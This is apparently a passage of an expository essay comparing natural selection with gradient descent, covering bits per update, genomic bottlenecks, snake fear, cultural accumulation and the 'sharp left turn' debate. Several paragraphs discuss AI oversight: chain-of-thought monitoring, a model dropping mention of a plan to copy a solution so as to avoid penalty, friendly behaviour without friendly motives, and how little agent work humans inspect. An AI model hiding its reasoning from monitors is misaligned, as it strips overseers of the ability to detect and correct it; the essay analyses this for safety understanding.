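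The kind of reward also matters. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, note that a population of one can work when the reward is the probability the model gave to the right answer, while training with right-or-wrong rewards often uses a population of about 30. They attribute most of the difference to the rewards and how the method standardizes them.

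Suppose two copies each answer one question, and each has a 50 percent chance of being right. Half the time they get the same result, and the update carries no information. If each answers eight questions, they tie about 20 percent of the time. When they don't tie, standardizing the two scores always turns them into +1 and −1, so a narrow win counts as much as a large one. Cho and Han conclude that failures with very small populations can come from such details of the method, at least for models that are already fairly capable.

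Selection on 30 copies still provides little information per update. Their complete ranking contains at most about 108 bits, yet updates with roughly this much information improved models with billions of weights. Evidently, tuning a pretrained model for a task like Countdown doesn't take much information.

### What a pass-or-fail reward carries

The bandwidth of gradient descent also falls sharply when training moves from predicting text to reinforcement learning. If an attempt passes with probability p, its result carries on average

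H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit if the model succeeds half the time, 0.47 bits at a success rate of 10 percent, and about 0.08 bits at 1 percent. A success at 1 percent is very informative, worth 6.6 bits, but 99 of every 100 attempts are failures that everybody expected.

In NVIDIA's training on reasoning problems, an update used 4,096 attempts, so pass-or-fail results could supply at most 4,096 bits. At a 1 percent success rate, they would supply about 330 bits. A large pretraining step could carry roughly 70,000 times the 4,096-bit maximum. Measured in bits, the reasoning update is closer to a generation of natural selection than to a pretraining step, and it falls within the wide range between Worden's limit and MacKay's.

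*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* describes a toy test of the difference, in which a learner has to memorize a random number. If the number is between 1 and 1,024, seeing the answer supplies all 10 bits at once, whereas a learner told only "right" or "wrong" needs about 512 guesses on average. The 60 training runs showed the predicted pattern. This is weak evidence about large models, though, and the author's attempt to repeat the test with a language model failed.

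*LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, 2025) provides better evidence. LoRA tunes a model by training a small low-rank addition to each layer while leaving the original weights unchanged. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion weights, the smallest possible addition has about 3 million trainable numbers. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, training only those numbers worked as well as training all the weights.

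A 2025 summary of *LoRA Without Regret* explains why. One experiment used 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so the rewards contained at most about 320,000 bits, which 3 million numbers could easily hold. Thinking Machines accepts that LoRA does worse on very large datasets that resemble pretraining, as one would expect if the amount of information were the limit. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, a guide to widely used training software, recommends smaller additions for reinforcement learning because each attempt supplies only about one bit.

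Researchers at the investment firm Bridgewater (2026) reduced the size of the update to a few kilobytes. They first trained a teacher model by reinforcement learning, with no limit on how many weights could change. They then trained a student to match the teacher token by token, while limiting the student's changes to a few kilobytes. Reinforcement learning under that limit had often given worse results. So a few kilobytes can be enough to store what the model learned, even though learning it from pass-or-fail rewards took a much larger update.

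### Why so few bits can do so much

The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) calls the success of reinforcement learning puzzling because the training provides so few bits of information. Some people have concluded from this that reinforcement learning can only bring out what the model already learned in pretraining.

Part of the answer is surely that choosing among existing approaches takes little information. If a pretrained model can already approach a problem in a thousand ways, 10 bits are enough to specify the best one. But computation can also turn a small amount of information into new ability. The result of a chess game is a win, a loss or a draw, so it carries at most 1.6 bits. AlphaZero started with little more than the rules and became far better than any human by searching through possible moves and training on what it found. Low bandwidth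 therefore limits how much information the environment can supply to a learner, but it doesn't set the same limit on how capable the learner becomes.

A few million bits is also a lot compared with recent human evolution. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning, made 5.3 million attempts, which supplied fewer than 5.3 million bits according to the summary of *LoRA Without Regret*. Worden estimates that the human brain could have gained at most 100,000 bits from evolution over 2 million years, which is about one-fiftieth of that upper limit.

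The argument that each outer update carries a lot of information is strong for pretraining, where every token provides a correction to the network. It is much weaker for reinforcement learning on long tasks, where an attempt can involve over 100,000 inner steps and yield at most one bit of information. Developers can get more information from each attempt by choosing problems the model solves about half the time, or by scoring individual tokens, as NVIDIA did when it combined several models.

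### What Yudkowsky and Soares infer

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that gradient descent gains more information per update than natural selection. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they estimate that selection on our ancestors could gain only a handful of bits per generation. They think gradient descent learns much more from a thousand batches of text than selection adds to genes over a thousand generations, and they call this the most important difference they know of between the two processes.

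They do not find it reassuring. Our ancestors benefited from looking honest and friendly, but a small genome had no room for a complete guide to deception. Genes that made people actually care about honesty and friendship were a simple way to produce much the same behaviour. Gradient descent can encode a huge number of conversational patterns, so it can produce friendly behaviour without friendly motives. On this view, people turned out as decent as they did partly because natural selection could pass so little information through the genome.

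This is a good objection to expecting AI training to repeat the history of human kindness. It is a less convincing reason to predict that training will produce only an appearance of kindness. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that gradient descent still somewhat favours simple solutions, and a wide channel also lets developers supply far more examples of the behaviour they want. They also point out that selection produced plenty of ruthless animals through an equally narrow channel. The narrowness therefore can't have been enough on its own to produce kindness.

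Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from 2024, has 126 layers with about four operations in each, so it can perform only about 500 steps in a row before it produces a token. Yudkowsky and Soares also offer a "wild guess" that such models make up for this limit with an enormous store of fairly shallow patterns, which only a wide channel could have filled. They add that the models of 2025 already seemed less shallow.

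The guess fits the toy model of Hubinger and colleagues, in which plentiful bits favour ready-made responses over search. Pretraining therefore exerts less pressure towards a powerful inner learner than natural selection did, at least where the training data covers the situations that matter. Reinforcement learning then builds on what pretraining stored. If it adds only a few kilobytes of information, it cannot add a large new collection of patterns, but it could change how the model uses the ones it has.

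## What selection and gradient descent can each change in a mind

Two updates that carry the same number of bits can have very different effects, depending on what they change. A gradient step changes the weights that compute a network's next output. Natural selection changes how common a gene is, genes influence how a brain grows, and the brain then learns for itself. The two processes differ in *directness*, which is how closely their updates act on the structures that do the thinking. If training can adjust those structures directly, an inner learner has fewer chances to develop in ways its developers did not want.

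### Learning to avoid snakes

Suppose that snakes kill some of the monkeys in a forest every year. Selection can make the monkeys more cautious, but only through several stages:

1. A mutation alters a gene that affects the growth of the brain. It might make some cells in the visual system respond more strongly to patterns like scales.
2. Monkeys that inherit the gene grow slightly different brains.
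3. Each of these monkeys learns about snakes from what it sees and from how other monkeys react.
4. They avoid snakes a little more often than the rest and leave more offspring, so the gene becomes more common.

A changed gene affects behaviour through growth and learning, which both take time. *The Saliency of Snake Scales and Leopard Rosettes to Infants* describes infant bonnet macaques that let go of their mothers and approach snakes fearlessly, until their mothers grab them. Older juveniles freeze or jump back. According to the paper, the ability to recognise snakes is innate but stays latent until the right experience activates it.

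Gradient descent changes a network's behaviour in only one stage. Suppose a network controls a small robot and gives stepping forward a probability of 80 percent when it sees a picture of a snake, though it should step back. Gradient descent adjusts the weights that contributed to the error, including any that detect scales and any that connect scales with stepping forward. The probability might fall to 70 percent the next time the network receives the picture. Gradient descent therefore improves the same network that made the mistake, whereas selection cannot improve a monkey that a snake has killed.

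### Why genes contain wiring rules

In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador explains why selection has to shape the brain's wiring indirectly. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons and at least 100 trillion connections between them. Naming the target of one connection takes about 37 bits, so a full wiring diagram would need about 3,700 trillion bits, some 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, and its genes can specify every one. A mammal's genes can only supply rules for wiring, a constraint Zador calls the *genomic bottleneck*. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours", for example, would produce a grid of any size. Evolution can change a connection only by changing the rules, whereas learning can change it directly.

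Selection still has a strong effect on behaviour. Zador's main claim is that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning. For example, two closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity, and pups raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents.

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested how much skill can pass through such a bottleneck. Their main network had about 600,000 weights and learned to recognise handwritten digits. A second network, with only about 2,000 weights, served as its genome. This genome network took the labels of any two neurons in the main network and produced the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the main network for a few steps and fitted the genome network to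 the resulting weights. They then restarted the main network from the weights the genome network produced, and repeated the cycle.

A main network built from the finished genome recognised 94 percent of new digits before any training of its own, compared with about 98 percent for an ordinary network after full training. A genome roughly a thousandth the size of the main network still gave 79 percent. On a harder set of colour photographs, a genome 92 times smaller than the main network gave 76 percent, compared with 89 percent after full training. The genome gave the photograph network a head start but did not make it learn faster afterwards.

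The experiment shows that a short recipe can contain a skill. It is much less informative about selection, because the researchers fitted the genome to weights that the main network had already learned. By contrast, a monkey's DNA does not change when the monkey learns to avoid snakes. The compression was also far milder than the 600,000-fold that a human brain would require.

### Concepts that genes cannot locate

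In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), Alex Turner argues that genes cannot specify some things even indirectly. His main example is the fear of death. To produce this fear directly, genes would have to build a circuit that activates whenever a person thinks about death. But people learn the concept of death during their lives, and it probably does not form at a predictable place in the brain, so the genes have no fixed point to connect the circuit to. Turner compares this with a developer who wants an AI to value trees. Before training, the developer cannot write a program that will examine the finished network and determine how many trees it believes there are.

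Turner doubts that genes can rely on each concept ending up in roughly the same place in every brain, because the brains of people blind from birth organise themselves very differently. If caring about others depended on a circuit wired to the usual location of the concept of a person, blind people should lose whatever that circuit contributes. In his last revision, he put the chance that genes can reach several interesting mental events of this kind at about 3 percent.

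He makes an exception for things the senses detect directly. Cells in the eye grow in predictable places, so genes could connect them to a circuit that responds to cute faces. But even basic vision depends partly on experience. A commenter quoted research on the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal. American undergraduates saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer, but the illusion had no effect on San foragers in the Kalahari.

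Snakes are an obvious test of Turner's claim. A reader of *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* objected that the genome plausibly encodes high-level concepts like "snake", and there is some evidence for this. *Snakes elicit specific neural responses in the human infant brain* mentions neurons in the macaque thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, that respond selectively to pictures of snakes. *Itsy Bitsy Spider…* describes one hypothesis that primates inherit a readiness to learn to fear snakes, and another that they inherit a fear that needs no learning.

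In *Revisiting the fear of snakes in children*, Souchet and Aubret (2016) asked 635 children to rate pictures as "nice" or "mean". The children rated snakes, pets and smiley faces as mean only when the pictures included triangular shapes. Souchet and Aubret suggest a simpler possibility, that early primates evolved an aversion to shapes like teeth and claws, and that snakes later exploited it with triangular heads and zigzag patterns. According to the review *Are Humans Prepared to Detect, Fear, and Avoid Snakes?*, the evidence is unsettled, and innate and learned processes probably both contribute.

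If Souchet and Aubret are right, genes specify a response to a shape, and children learn the concept of a snake afterwards. Turner's argument allows for such an innate response, but the response could still influence the concept. Another commenter on Turner's essay gave the example of imprinting. A newly hatched chick follows large things that move nearby, which are nearly always its parents, and soon learns to recognise them. The innate detector is crude enough that a chick can imprint on a human or a glider instead. Turner replied that imprinting relies on things the chick can see, so it does not show that genes can find a learned concept.

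A third commenter pointed out that genes were already controlling hunger and fear through the body before complex brains evolved. The newer parts of the brain learn to predict those bodily signals. Just thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon can therefore set off the old fear response, although no gene specifies what a weapon is. Turner agreed that his essay should have discussed this more, but he asked for evidence that this mechanism gives genes access to abstract concepts.

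"Inaccessible" seems too strong when a simple cue reliably accompanies the concept, as one may for snakes. It fits much better for a concept like how many great-grandchildren a monkey will have, because nothing the monkey can see or feel corresponds to that number. Selection could therefore only favour drives towards things that used to go along with having descendants, such as food and sex.

Because the gradient covers every weight, training can adjust the robot's concept of a snake wherever it forms in the network, even if the location is not known in advance.

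Gradient descent can also correct a network while it is still learning. If a young monkey starts treating snakes as toys, its mother may intervene, but selection will not. Because selection shapes how brains learn without correcting what they learn, Pope objects to a common description of human history in which people were "trained" in the ancestral environment and then "deployed" in the modern one. He regards a person born today as a fresh training run on different data. On this view, a modern person's use of contraception tells us little about how one trained system behaves when its surroundings change. This is reasonable for people who grew up in the modern world, but less convincing for those who first came across contraception as adults, since the same brain then faced a new option, although it was still learning.

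### What gradient descent leaves uncorrected

Gradient descent can change any weight, but it corrects only those that affect the error in training. In the one-weight network from earlier, the slope of the error was 2x(wx − y). If the input x is 0, the slope is 0 for any weight w, so even a badly wrong weight doesn't change. Similarly, in a large network, if the robot trains only on dry land, training won't correct its response to a snake in water. Training may still change that response by accident, because networks use the same weights for many purposes.

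Training can also produce the right output for the wrong reason. Suppose every snake in the robot's training pictures lies in long grass, and grass appears in no other picture. A simple network has one weight for "snake" and one for "grass", adds up the weights for whatever is present, and should output 1 when the robot should step back. If both weights start at 0, they receive identical corrections and end at 0.5 each, so a snake on bare rock produces an output of only 0.5. If the grass weight starts at 1 and the snake weight at 0, the output is already correct on every training picture. The gradient is then zero, so training changes nothing, and the network outputs 0 for a snake on bare rock.

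In this example, gradient descent has full access to both weights, but the error depends only on their sum. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly write on the website for *If Anyone Builds It* that selection and gradient descent both blindly adjust inner parts to produce some outward behaviour, and that a system does not have to get drunk to predict what drunk people will say. Developers could fix the problem in the snake example by adding pictures of snakes on rocks, but they would have to notice it first.

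A third limit applies after training ends. Suppose a language model controls the robot, and somebody gives it a field guide that wrongly lists a viper as harmless. The model may learn this from its context and steer the robot up to the viper, with no gradient step to correct it. Gradient descent shaped how the model responds to what it reads, just as selection shaped how a monkey learns, but neither process corrects what the learner then concludes. Developers can find the mistake in the logs and train on it later, which is much faster than waiting for another generation of monkeys but still too late to protect that robot.

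### Training on a chain of thought

Readers of Pope's essay discussed in the comments whether long *chains of thought* (the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers) recreate evolution's two levels. One reader gave the main reply, that developers can set up training to act on the contents of the reasoning. The reader added that a model does not start each chain from random weights and already contains a representation of human values, which could be useful in the reasoning. This differs from a newborn brain, but a system can represent human values without pursuing them.

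Ordinary pass-or-fail training makes some use of the contents of a model's reasoning, because a success makes every token of that reasoning more probable, including the steps that didn't help. Natural selection would do something similar if a finch that survived a drought passed on a memory of everywhere it had looked for seeds, including the places where it found none. To correct one particular thought, a person or another model has to read the reasoning and score it.

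Developers may choose not to grade a model's chains of thought during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's post *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* explains that monitoring these chains has been an effective way to detect misaligned behaviour. OpenAI aims not to grade them because it expects that enough pressure on them would make them less useful for monitoring. This is a sensible concern, because a model that loses reward for writing that it plans to copy a solution can avoid the penalty either by no longer copying or by no longer mentioning the plan.

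OpenAI has not kept to this policy perfectly. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that in some of the training for recent OpenAI models, the graders, which are language models that score transcripts, had access to the models' chains of thought. OpenAI's evidence made it less concerned about these incidents, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis. So training on the contents of reasoning is possible, but at least one major developer tries to avoid it.

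The commenter on Pope's essay also expected that training would eventually lead models to reason in something other than human language, because language is not the best way to represent every problem. Gradient descent could still adjust the weights that produced such reasoning, but developers would find it much harder to decide which thoughts to reward if they could not read them.

### What selection can change and gradient descent usually cannot

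In an ordinary training run, gradient descent adjusts the weights within a fixed design. The number of layers, the operations in each layer and the rule for updating the weights all stay the same. Selection can change the equivalent of any of these. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in a footnote that selection can sometimes find deeper and more powerful tricks because it tries out different ways for genes to build an organism.

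Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues argue in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (2025) that this freedom helps living things cope with situations nobody foresaw. Zebra mussels reached the Great Lakes from Europe in the late 1980s in the ballast tanks of ships. The lakes were unlike anything in their evolutionary past, but the mussels spread rapidly and outcompeted native species. The title refers to the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty. Before anyone had thought of the wheel, for example, nobody could have estimated the probability of its invention.

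Lehman and colleagues attribute evolution's robustness to four conditions. First, lineages that cannot persist eventually die out. Second, evolution keeps producing varied ways of living, each in effect a bet on the future. Third, one species' adaptations create new problems for others. Finally, selection can revise any part of the learning machinery. Mammals, for instance, often react to a few simple visual features that suggest a predator, with less processing than usual and many false alarms. Selection could favour this shortcut because a slow response is often fatal. A typical neural network performs the same sequence of calculations whether or not the situation is dangerous.

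In reinforcement learning, developers usually train one system on the situations they expect, then release it into a world that keeps changing. The standard objective also gives distant events less weight by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99, a disaster 1,000 steps away has about 0.00004 times the weight of an immediate one. Natural selection applies no such discount. Trilobites flourished for more than 200 million years and still died out after better-adapted animals, such as early jawed fish, appeared.

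Training a system to learn does not necessarily solve this. If its training tasks cover everything in the test, the best strategy is to identify the familiar task and apply a solution it has already practised. Lehman and colleagues argue that such a system may never need a general ability to learn, and may struggle with something really new. The same concern applies to in-context learning, which they describe as a form of meta-learning that emerged from training.

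The argument explains the robustness of life as a whole better than that of any particular animal. Zebra mussels are also a selective example, because people notice the species that invade a lake and not the ones that die in the ballast tank. The trilobites met all four conditions and still went extinct. Evolution becomes robust by trying an enormous number of variants and letting most of the failures die, which a developer could not do with a product that people rely on.

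Lehman and colleagues do not recommend replacing gradient descent with evolutionary algorithms. Most of these algorithms soon settle on one kind of solution, so they lack the variety that made natural evolution robust. They also acknowledge that broad training data lets language models handle a very wide range of situations, and that the failures of current models keep changing.

AI development also involves more than gradient descent. Engineers change the design of networks and their learning rules, and the search that produced DiscoRL automated part of that work. Lehman and colleagues object that this depends on researchers finding and patching each weakness, when nobody can foresee them all. That is true, but selection has no foresight either, and it responds much more slowly. A species that meets a new predator may wait many generations for a useful mutation, while engineers who see a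 robot walk up to a viper can start changing its learning algorithm the same day.

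## Whether what the inner learner learns is kept

If the robot survives meeting the viper, it may work out that the field guide is wrong. But unless something stores that conclusion outside its context, the next robot will read the same guide and make the same mistake. *Accumulation* means keeping what one learner has learned so that later learners can start from it. Pope thinks accumulation explains how people outpaced natural selection, and that AI training won't see a similar jump.

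### Pope's explanation of the human case

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope describes the history of an animal species as a repeating cycle. A generation is born, its members learn throughout their lives, and what they learned is lost when they die. Selection then slightly changes the mix of genes, and the next generation starts from the new mix. On this account, brains had always learned much faster than selection, but each generation's learning was lost.

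Human culture changed this by letting adults pass on part of what they had learned, so their children had better material to learn from. Pope compares this to *distillation*, in which one network learns from the outputs of another. He thinks human brains had long been improving smoothly, but that these improvements made little difference until knowledge could build up. On this view, the jump came from removing an obstacle and didn't require a sudden improvement in the brain.

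Pope counts 1.2 billion brain updates per generation. If only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns becomes a lasting part of culture, about 120,000 updates' worth remains, compared with one update from selection. He rounds this to 100,000 times faster than selection.

The calculation assumes that a brain update is worth at least as much as a generation of selection. Pope thinks it is probably worth more, because brains seem to use a better learning method. Even if it were worth a thousandth as much, culture would still be about 120 times faster.

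The calculation is more sensitive to whether the knowledge lasts. Suppose each generation keeps a fraction r of the knowledge it inherits and adds a fixed amount a of its own. If r is less than 1, the total approaches a ceiling of a/(1 − r). The ceiling is twice what one generation adds if the species keeps half of what it inherits, ten times if it keeps 90 percent, and a hundred times if it keeps 99 percent. The total grows forever only if nothing is lost. So parents could teach their young for a million years, and the species could still know no more than it did after the first few dozen generations.

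Pope infers that AI developers can't make a comparable gain by starting to keep what their models learn, because gradient descent already keeps it. Each update changes the weights that the next one starts from, so learning isn't lost between updates as it is when an animal dies. Developers do usually train new models from scratch, but Pope replies that each leading model uses several times more computing power than the last. If each used ten times as much, all the earlier models together would have used only about 11 percent as much as the newest one. If each used twice as much, reusing all the earlier work perfectly would at most double the computing power behind the newest model. Both gains are tiny compared with a factor of 100,000.

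This argument is convincing for the compute used in training, but it leaves out what models work out after training. A model might spend two hours discovering how a badly documented program behaves, then lose all of it when the session ends. That is much closer to an animal's learning being lost when it dies. It is hard to say how much knowledge is lost this way, because many sessions only rediscover things that people or other copies of the model already know.

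### What other animals pass on

Jan Kulveit (2023), in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, disputes Pope's account of evolution, arguing that death never erased everything an animal had learned. Many animals teach their young or let them learn by imitation, mothers pass on hormones and useful microbes, and beavers leave dams behind. Passing on information is so useful that ways of doing it have evolved repeatedly. Kulveit therefore finds it suspicious that such an enormous benefit would have gone unused until humans came along.

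Kulveit's main example is mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey does something and when it sees another animal do the same thing. They make up about 10 percent of the neurons in two regions of the monkey cortex. Kulveit takes this as a sign that monkeys can copy a great deal from their parents. The evidence is suggestive at best, because a neuron can respond to another animal's movement without helping the monkey learn it.

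Pope answered that all these channels were already full. They give each generation a head start over what its genes provide, but the head start doesn't grow, which corresponds to the ceiling in the simple model above. Kulveit replied that imitation could probably carry more than animals use it for, so something else must have been the limit. Perhaps learning more wasn't worthwhile, or the young couldn't absorb it. If so, a wider channel alone would not have caused a takeoff.

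Kulveit suggests that culture was a second evolutionary process, in which ideas spread from brain to brain. Once an idea produces more than one copy of itself on average, it can spread like an epidemic, and better versions can displace worse ones. Through this process people gained symbolic language, trade, and fire, which reduced the energy they spent on digestion. Language looks to him more like a software upgrade than a larger supply of data. Similarly, putting a modem at each end of an old telephone line lets the same wires carry much more information.

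He illustrates this with an invented story in which an ancestor who repeats one exact sequence of 128 bits can cast a spell that raises fitness by 50 percent. The sequence is only 16 bytes, so almost any channel could carry it. But nobody benefits until someone finds it by chance, and then the full advantage comes at once.

We can't easily determine whether children's unusual talent for absorbing knowledge caused culture or resulted from it by comparing living people with chimpanzees. Kulveit estimates that selection has acted on people for about 10,000 generations in surroundings shaped by culture, which could have produced this talent. Similarly, chihuahuas are much more harmless than wolves, but this doesn't mean that their ancestors were unusually harmless wolves.

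The archaeological record is consistent with both accounts. One of Kulveit's commenters says that Neanderthal stone tools stayed functionally identical for about 500,000 years, while the technology of *Homo sapiens* advanced faster and faster. This fits Pope's contrast between a fixed head start and a growing one. Another notes that our species appeared about 300,000 years ago without an impressive jump in technology, and that farming began only about 12,000 years ago. If people could already pass on knowledge well at the start, the effects took a very long time to appear.

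Kulveit's objection is stronger against Pope's confidence than against his explanation. Humans plainly began to accumulate knowledge in a way that other animals had not, and language may have let them lose less of it. But the two accounts have different implications for AI. If our ancestors lacked only a way to pass on large amounts of data, language models already have one, because they train on a large share of what people have written. If our ancestors instead lacked a particular trick, AI systems may lack one too, and we couldn't tell by measuring how much data they use.

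One candidate is a code that lets models share what they learn more efficiently than human language does. A commenter suggests that models might develop such a code among themselves, and expects a sharp left turn when they do. Kulveit notes that developers currently transfer what a model has learned by having it write a huge number of examples in ordinary language and training another model on them. This works, but it is inefficient.

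### Generating, selecting and keeping ideas

Byrnes has a different complaint. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, he says that Pope concentrates on how well people transmit ideas, notes that language models do this well too, and concludes that no jump is coming. But Byrnes thinks progress takes three things:

1. *Generation*: something produces and spreads new ideas.
2. *Selection*: something picks out the ideas that are true or useful.
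3. *Open-ended accumulation*: new ideas build on the ones that survived, without a fixed limit.

Natural selection and science each have their own version of all three. A system that only generates ideas can still help people who select among them, but without those people it may produce more and more nonsense. Byrnes's example is the misleading AI-generated images that have flooded search results.

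Selection can rely on outside evidence or on judgement. Natural selection uses only outside evidence, which is practical because it can tolerate a huge number of failures. At the other extreme, Byrnes imagines locking a group of mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper. They would come out knowing more mathematics without any new data, because they can tell which ideas make sense and fit together. A program such as Lean can check a formal proof with complete reliability, but no such program exists for law, military strategy or running a business.

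Pope had in fact said something about selection in an earlier exchange with the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in the comments on Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023). He described a loop by which a model can improve on its own training data:

1. Developers train a model on some data.
2. The model produces many outputs, and a scorer keeps the best ones. The scorer could be a person, another model or a program that runs the output and checks the result.
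3. Developers train a new model on the outputs that the scorer kept.
4. They repeat the process, perhaps using the new model to build a better scorer.

The loop works only while the scores reflect real quality, which is hardest to ensure on problems the model is bad at. Suppose a scorer accepts every correct answer but also 5 percent of the wrong ones. If the model gets half of 10,000 familiar problems right, the scorer keeps 5,000 correct answers and 250 wrong ones, so 95 percent of the new training data is correct. If the model gets only 1 percent of 10,000 difficult problems right, the same scorer keeps 100 correct answers and 495 wrong ones, so only 17 percent of the data is correct.

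Pope expects that in most fields the scores will drift away from real quality, and that the loop will then stop helping. He considers chess and formal mathematics exceptions. Mowshowitz agrees that a model's best available scorer will usually plateau, but worries that each new model will also inherit the scorer's flaws, which could grow each round.

Byrnes accepts that the loop is part of the answer but thinks it misses how judgement improves. People who spend years on mathematics get better at recognising promising ideas, even without a proof checker to correct them. He also disagrees with Pope's suggestion that a fast takeoff through new data would depend on how quickly an AI can gather it. Some scientists have always made much more lasting progress than others from the same amount of measurement, because they knew what to measure and how to interpret the results. This seems right, though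 even scientists with good judgement sometimes need an experiment to find out where they have gone wrong.

### The rule about exploding cars

Pope concludes from his explanation that if we understand the mechanism behind the human jump, and AI development lacks that mechanism, we have no reason to mention evolution when forecasting AI progress, even as an illustration.

Pope illustrates the rule with a story about cars. Engineers have built several prototypes, none of which has ever exploded. Somebody warns that more powerful versions might explode, because cars built by a company called EVO-Inc. did. The engineers find that insane space clowns ran EVO-Inc. and used landmines as hubcaps. Pope thinks other car makers can learn practically nothing from this. Studying EVO-Inc.'s crashes could even mislead them into putting armour between the driver and the wheels, which would do nothing to stop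 a fuel tank from igniting.

Mowshowitz objects that this rule would exclude almost every historical comparison, since mechanisms always differ. He would also learn from EVO-Inc, because if a major manufacturer had put landmines on its cars and still dominated the market, he would trust car makers less to notice obvious dangers.

His best argument rests on a comparison between our history and an imagined one. If civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years, and people had consciously tried to have as many descendants as possible, it would be strange not to feel at least somewhat more relaxed about AI. If that history would have been reassuring, the actual one has to be at least slightly worrying.

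Pope replied in terms of probability. Suppose we start with a 20 percent chance that optimization processes have some general tendency to produce sudden jumps in ability, and that such a tendency would have made the human jump certain. How much the jump tells us then depends on how likely it was without any such tendency:

| Chance of the human jump without a general tendency | Chance of a general tendency after seeing the jump |
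|---|---|
| 1% | 96% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 20%, unchanged |

Pope, in the last row, thinks death and culture made a jump practically certain, so seeing one should not change anyone's mind. He also says Mowshowitz's gradual history would contradict nearly everything he himself believes about how optimization works.

The reasoning is valid, but the last row requires a lot of confidence about prehistory. Kulveit's objection matters most here, because the rule applies only if we understand the mechanism, and Kulveit thinks we don't. Someone who accepts most of Pope's story but isn't sure of it should be somewhere above the last row and treat the human jump as weak evidence. Mowshowitz seems to go further, but he agrees that if the outcome was inevitable, we should discuss the mechanisms that made it so instead of citing evolution.

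Pope applies the same rule to comparisons between evolution and programmers, so stories like Ev's would not persuade him either. He is much more willing to draw conclusions about AI from human brains. For example, people need far less training data than GPT-4 did, so he infers that some far more data-efficient learning system must exist.

### What today's systems keep

Byrnes judged in January 2025 that publicly available models did not have all three ingredients to any significant degree. People can discard beliefs they realise are wrong, and new editions of textbooks drop ideas that have failed. Byrnes thought the models had nothing comparable, because they could build on their own conclusions only within a context window or when developers retrained them. He added, half-jokingly, that his judgment might already be out of date.

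Kulveit had earlier proposed a simple test in which someone explains something new to GPT-4, then opens a new chat to check whether the model has retained it. A model with fixed weights will still fail unless something carries the information into the new chat. Several methods can now do this, each with its own weakness.

| Where the result is stored | Who can start from it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
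| The context | The same session only | Everything goes when the session ends |
| Notes, summaries or memory files | Any later session that reads them | A growing pile of notes is hard to search |
| Training data for a later model | Every copy of that model | Training also preserves mistakes that nobody caught |
| The weights of a model already in use | Every later session with those weights | New training can damage old skills |

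Notes are the easiest form of memory to add, and methods such as CompactionRL already train models to write summaries that they can continue from. But Nemotron 3 Ultra's scores on long inputs suggest that a model that simply rereads all its notes will use them less well as they accumulate.

Changing the weights avoids rereading, and the updates can take little storage. A few kilobytes per update were enough in Bridgewater's experiments, and at that size a million updates would fit in a few gigabytes. The harder problems are deciding which conclusions to keep and combining many updates without damaging the model's existing abilities. Researchers are working on ways to update weights after deployment, but companies still mostly release new weights as a new version of the model.

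The case for all three ingredients is stronger where a program can do the selecting. The language-model agents that search for better training algorithms use test results to choose between their own ideas, and the next search can begin from the best one. Byrnes's judgement is therefore too broad for these systems in 2026. It is more accurate in fields without a reliable score, where people still do most of the selecting.

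If these methods improve, copies of a model could share what they learn much more directly than animals can. A person has to learn from a lesson or a book what somebody else already knows, but once developers put what one copy has learned into the weights, every copy has it. With good selection and storage, what separate copies learn could become a single growing body of knowledge. This part of Pope's argument looks least secure, because he compared the compute in successive training runs and did not estimate how much useful learning deployed models lose.

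### AI systems that do AI research

Pope thought rapid progress could still happen if AI systems contributed to AI research or sought out new training data that gave them useful abilities. He expected either to be less abrupt than the human jump and easier to manage, because developers could experiment along the way. He thought the search for new data was riskier, since a model's values depend much more on its data than on details such as the choice of optimizer.

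He also expected methods for making models behave well to keep working after most research advances. He listed eight such methods and eleven advances, and did not expect any method to conflict catastrophically with any advance. This was a prediction rather than an experimental result, and he called for researchers to measure the conflicts.

Mowshowitz sees a closer resemblance to the human case, comparing AI systems that improve AI research to people working out how to educate other people. He would expect progress to speed up by orders of magnitude if a system could do a human researcher's work faster and in many copies. Pope replied that a fast takeoff alone is not a sharp left turn, which also requires alignment to fail.

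Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published measurements of its own research in September 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* (2026) reports that the company examined internal records, including Slack messages, and rated the work on a six-level scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. At level 3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and at level 5 it works without people. Claude reached level 4 in 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, but did not reach level 5 in any area.

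Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* (2026) that more than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, and that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's most-used internal platform at any given time. No group of people could read everything so many agents do. Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those go to a person. The monitors look for dangerous behaviour and don't judge the quality of the research, but the figures show how little of the work people inspect directly.

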